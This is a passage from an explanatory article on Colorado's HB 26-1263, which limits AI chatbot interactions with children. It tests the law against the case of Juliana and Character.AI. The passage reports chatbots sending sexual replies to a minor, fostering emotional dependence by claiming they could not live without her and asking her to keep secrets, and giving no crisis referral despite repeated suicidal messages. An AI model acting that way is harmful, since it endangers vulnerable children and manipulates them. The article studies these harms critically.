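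Character.AI could have answered that the law requires companies to take measures but doesn't require those measures to always work. The company already prohibited erotic chats in 2023, and no filter catches everything. But it later built its teen model in about a month, which suggests it could have done more for Juliana a year earlier. ParentsTogether Action's researchers still received hundreds of sexual replies after that model came out, so the law might have reduced the sexual messages Juliana received without ending them.

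A company that cannot control its chatbot can still keep minors away from it, as Character.AI did in November 2025. Because this is always technically feasible, the standard could be very strict if, as Healthier Colorado maintains, cost is irrelevant. But a court might hesitate to turn a rule about safety measures into a ban on serving minors.

Montoya objected that the phrase "technically feasible" gave technology companies too much deference, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. The objection is weaker in her daughter's case than it might be elsewhere, because the company soon built some of the safeguards it had lacked, and a state lawyer could cite them as evidence of what was possible. Supporters did not always describe the standard consistently. Democratic legislators said in a release on Capitol Releases that companies must take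 "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual content, which is closer to the wording the sponsors had given up.

The Senate added a second duty, to have a protocol for ending sexual conversations. Senator Kyle Mullica wanted it to apply even when the chatbot started the conversation. The legislature's summary describes a narrower duty, under which the chatbot must "stop engaging" in response to "a user prompt regarding sexual conduct with a minor."

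Juliana wrote messages such as "I'd like it if you stopped." Any message to a chatbot is a prompt, and in context this one was about sexual conduct, so the duty should have applied. An operator could still argue that the protocol covers only users who ask for sexual content. It would have a better case with her other early reply, "I don't know," which software could miss if it checked each message on its own. The safest design would check the chatbot's messages as well as the child's, and the general duty to prevent sexual content already supports doing so.

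### Simulated emotional dependence

The House version restricted replies that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports." Its three examples were claiming to be human or sentient, making romantic or sexual innuendos, and role-playing a romance between an adult and a minor. According to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the enacted law still covers isolation from real-world supports.

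One bot told Juliana that it could not live without her, a clear example of simulated dependence. The law would have required Character.AI to try to prevent such messages.

Hero's replies are harder to classify because they combined promises of loyalty with advice to talk to people and go to therapy. An operator could say that this was ordinary kindness and the opposite of isolation. It could also argue that a chatbot "simulates" dependence by pretending to need the user, whereas Juliana's parents alleged that she came to need the chatbot. A warm, patient character could make a lonely child dependent on it without claiming to need her.

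Montoya's criticism is strongest here. The grooming amendment that the House rejected would have covered a pattern of conduct, but the enacted law seems to apply to individual replies. Many of the replies that allegedly drew Juliana in would seem harmless on their own. The bot that asked her for a secret and promised to keep it might not have broken the rule.

### How the app would have had to respond to suicidal messages

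Operators must have a protocol for responding to messages about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must refer the user to a crisis service. This applies to users of any age, so Character.AI could not have avoided the requirement by saying it thought Juliana was an adult. Because she made dozens of open statements about suicide and the app had no crisis pop-up, the company would have had almost no defense.

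The referral might not have changed what Juliana did, for the same reasons a crisis pop-up might not have, but she would have seen it repeatedly over several weeks.

The House version went further by requiring "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators." Juliana's messages were both repeated and severe. Summaries of the enacted law don't mention escalation, but that is weak evidence that the Senate removed the requirement, because the May summary of the House version in the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's revised *HB 26-1263* (2026) also left it out.

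The House version does not define escalation. Even if the requirement survived, an operator could show a larger notice, remove the character from the conversation, or have a trained person read the messages. Only the last comes close to what Montoya wanted, but a company could show a larger notice and say that it had complied.

The House version does not require an operator to contact a parent. It also excludes police from the crisis services to which a chatbot must refer users. This is understandable because a police visit can frighten someone in distress and make others less willing to speak openly. The exclusion does not prevent an operator from alerting someone else.

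Under another clause of the enacted law, operators do not have to disclose confidential information. A company could cite that clause as a reason to keep a child's messages from her parents, but the clause does not forbid a warning.

Montoya's objection to this part of the law is valid because an operator could comply without telling any adult what a child was writing.

### Parental tools and annual reports

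Operators must give minors and their parents tools to manage the child's privacy and account settings. Under the House version, minors can decide whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and whether the company may train its AI on their data.

The introduced bill required these tools for parents of children 13 and older only "as appropriate, based on relevant risks." Juliana was 13, so this weaker requirement would have applied to her parents. The House removed the qualification, and the Senate committee then merged the two age groups.

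Another weakness in the law is that the change would not have helped her parents, who could not adjust the settings of an app they did not know she had. The House version does not require operators to ask a parent's permission when a child signs up, or to tell a parent that the account exists. An operator could comply by putting parental tools in a menu and waiting for a parent to find them. Managing settings also gives parents much less oversight than reading messages or receiving an alert would.

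Some teenagers would be worse off if their parents received everything they wrote, especially teenagers confiding about trouble at home. But a notice that a child has opened an account would reveal very little, and it would have given Juliana's parents the name of the app in August 2023.

From July 2027, operators must also report to the attorney general each year the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal messages. The House version requires them to use evidence-based methods and leave out personal information, and it requires the attorney general to publish the data. The first reports will cover 2026, before the duties begin, so figures from the law's first year will not be public until 2028.

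A report would not have helped Juliana in time, but it could have exposed the problem. An app without a crisis pop-up would have had few or no referrals to count, and a count near zero from an app with millions of users would have given a regulator good reason to ask questions.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The bill as introduced set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The House raised it to $5,000 and counted each unlawful chatbot reply as a separate violation. The legislative staff's final note no longer lists a special penalty. Healthier Colorado says violations carry a $20,000 penalty under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, with no overall limit.

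These accounts are consistent. The earlier versions replaced the general consumer protection penalty with a smaller one, so the Senate may have raised the penalty for each violation by deleting the smaller amount, which would bring the general one back. But if it also removed the rule that each reply counts as a separate violation, the state will have to convince a court of how many violations there were.

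If a court counted a missing referral as a separate violation for each of the 55 times Juliana reportedly told Hero that she felt suicidal, the penalties would total $275,000 at the House's rate and up to $1.1 million at the general rate. If it treated the missing protocol as a single violation, the maximum would be $20,000. Either way, the money would go to the state, not to her parents.

The attorney general is the law's main enforcer. In May, legislative staff expected that local district attorneys might investigate some complaints under the House version, but their final note does not mention district attorneys.

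Families probably cannot sue under HB 1263 itself. Neither the introduced bill nor the House version gave them that right, and both placed the penalty under the heading "Enforcement by attorney general." Colorado's consumer protection law lets people sue over some deceptive practices, so a lawyer might try that route. But when legislators added a section on AI to that law in 2024, they made the attorney general the section's only enforcer.

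Parents can still bring negligence and product liability claims like those Juliana's parents brought, and a violation of HB 1263 might help them show that a company was careless. But a company that had followed the law could tell a jury that it did everything Colorado required. This is the strongest argument for Montoya's description of the bill as protection for platforms. Compliance doesn't usually settle whether a company was careful enough, but some jurors would count it in the company's favor.

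The introduced bill also said that it created no liability for the developer of an AI system that another company turned into a chatbot, but the House removed this clause. Google, as a supplier of AI, might have welcomed the clause, but the clause would not have defeated the Montoya suit because it limited only liability under the new law.

### How it compares with California's law

California and New York adopted rules for AI companions before Colorado did, though some reports have described Colorado's law as the first of its kind. New York's rules took effect in November 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, more than seven months before Polis signed HB 1263, and the California law took effect on January 1, 2026.

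SB 243 covers companion chatbots, while Colorado's law covers a wider range of conversational services. Both laws require crisis referrals and regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. Neither would have required Character.AI to tell Juliana's parents about her messages.

Colorado's rule on sexual content would have protected Juliana better than California's. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexual images for a minor or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Much of a written sexual role-play could fall outside that rule, and Juliana's conversations were mostly, if not entirely, in writing. Colorado also restricts simulated emotional dependence, which SB 243 does not specifically address.

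California's law lets someone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. Healthier Colorado called HB 1263 the strongest law in the country on child safety and conversational AI. That is fair for some of its duties and perhaps its penalties, but a parent in Montoya's position would have had a clearer right to sue in California.

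### The attorney general's rules

The office of Attorney General Phil Weiser began work on detailed rules soon after the bill passed. HB 1263 does not require any, but the office thought that they would make companies' duties clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It was particularly concerned about the annual reports, because the law lets the attorney general ask for more data on how well safeguards work without saying what data. (The same web page gives July 1 as the date Polis signed the bill, but the legislature's record shows May 29.)

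The office took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, 2026, and on August 11 published draft rules that also cover a separate law on automated decisions in areas such as employment. It promised a revised draft by September 23 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect on January 1, the same day the companies' duties begin, and warned businesses that the rules would create more work than the laws suggest.

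One dispute was over the law's scope. The draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) treats a chatbot as open to the public if consumers can get it "directly through a product or service." NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, said the law was mainly about companion-style chatbots and wanted the rules to exclude general-purpose productivity tools. The law would cover Character.AI on either view. But excluding general-purpose assistants would leave out some chatbots that teenagers confide in, such as ChatGPT, which many people use for work and homework and in which Adam Raine confided.

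On the other side, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (2026), which campaign for privacy, consumers and children, welcomed the decision to write rules that support consumer protection.

Rules could address some of Montoya's objections by defining when a company "knows" a user's age and, if the signed act kept the House's escalation requirement, specifying what the company must do after repeated suicidal messages. They probably could not require companies to notify parents, because an agency can clarify a law but cannot freely add what the legislature left out. Montoya would need a new bill for that. Weiser's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will handle most of the early enforcement.

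### Whether federal law could override it

Congress could replace state chatbot laws with a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

Trump's order criticized Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination, which legislators have since rewritten. But the order said that the proposed federal law should not override state child safety protections, a description that fits much of HB 1263. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and only Congress or a court could stop Colorado from enforcing HB 1263.

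A U.S. House bill, the *Conversational AI Services Act*, addresses many of the same issues. Posted by Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, it would require "reasonable efforts" to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. It would require a general AI disclosure only when a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. Colorado's bill had nearly the same wording on both points when it was introduced, but the state House strengthened it. Children in Colorado could lose those improvements if Congress passed the federal bill and made it replace state law, but HB 1263 would still apply if Congress let states keep stricter rules.
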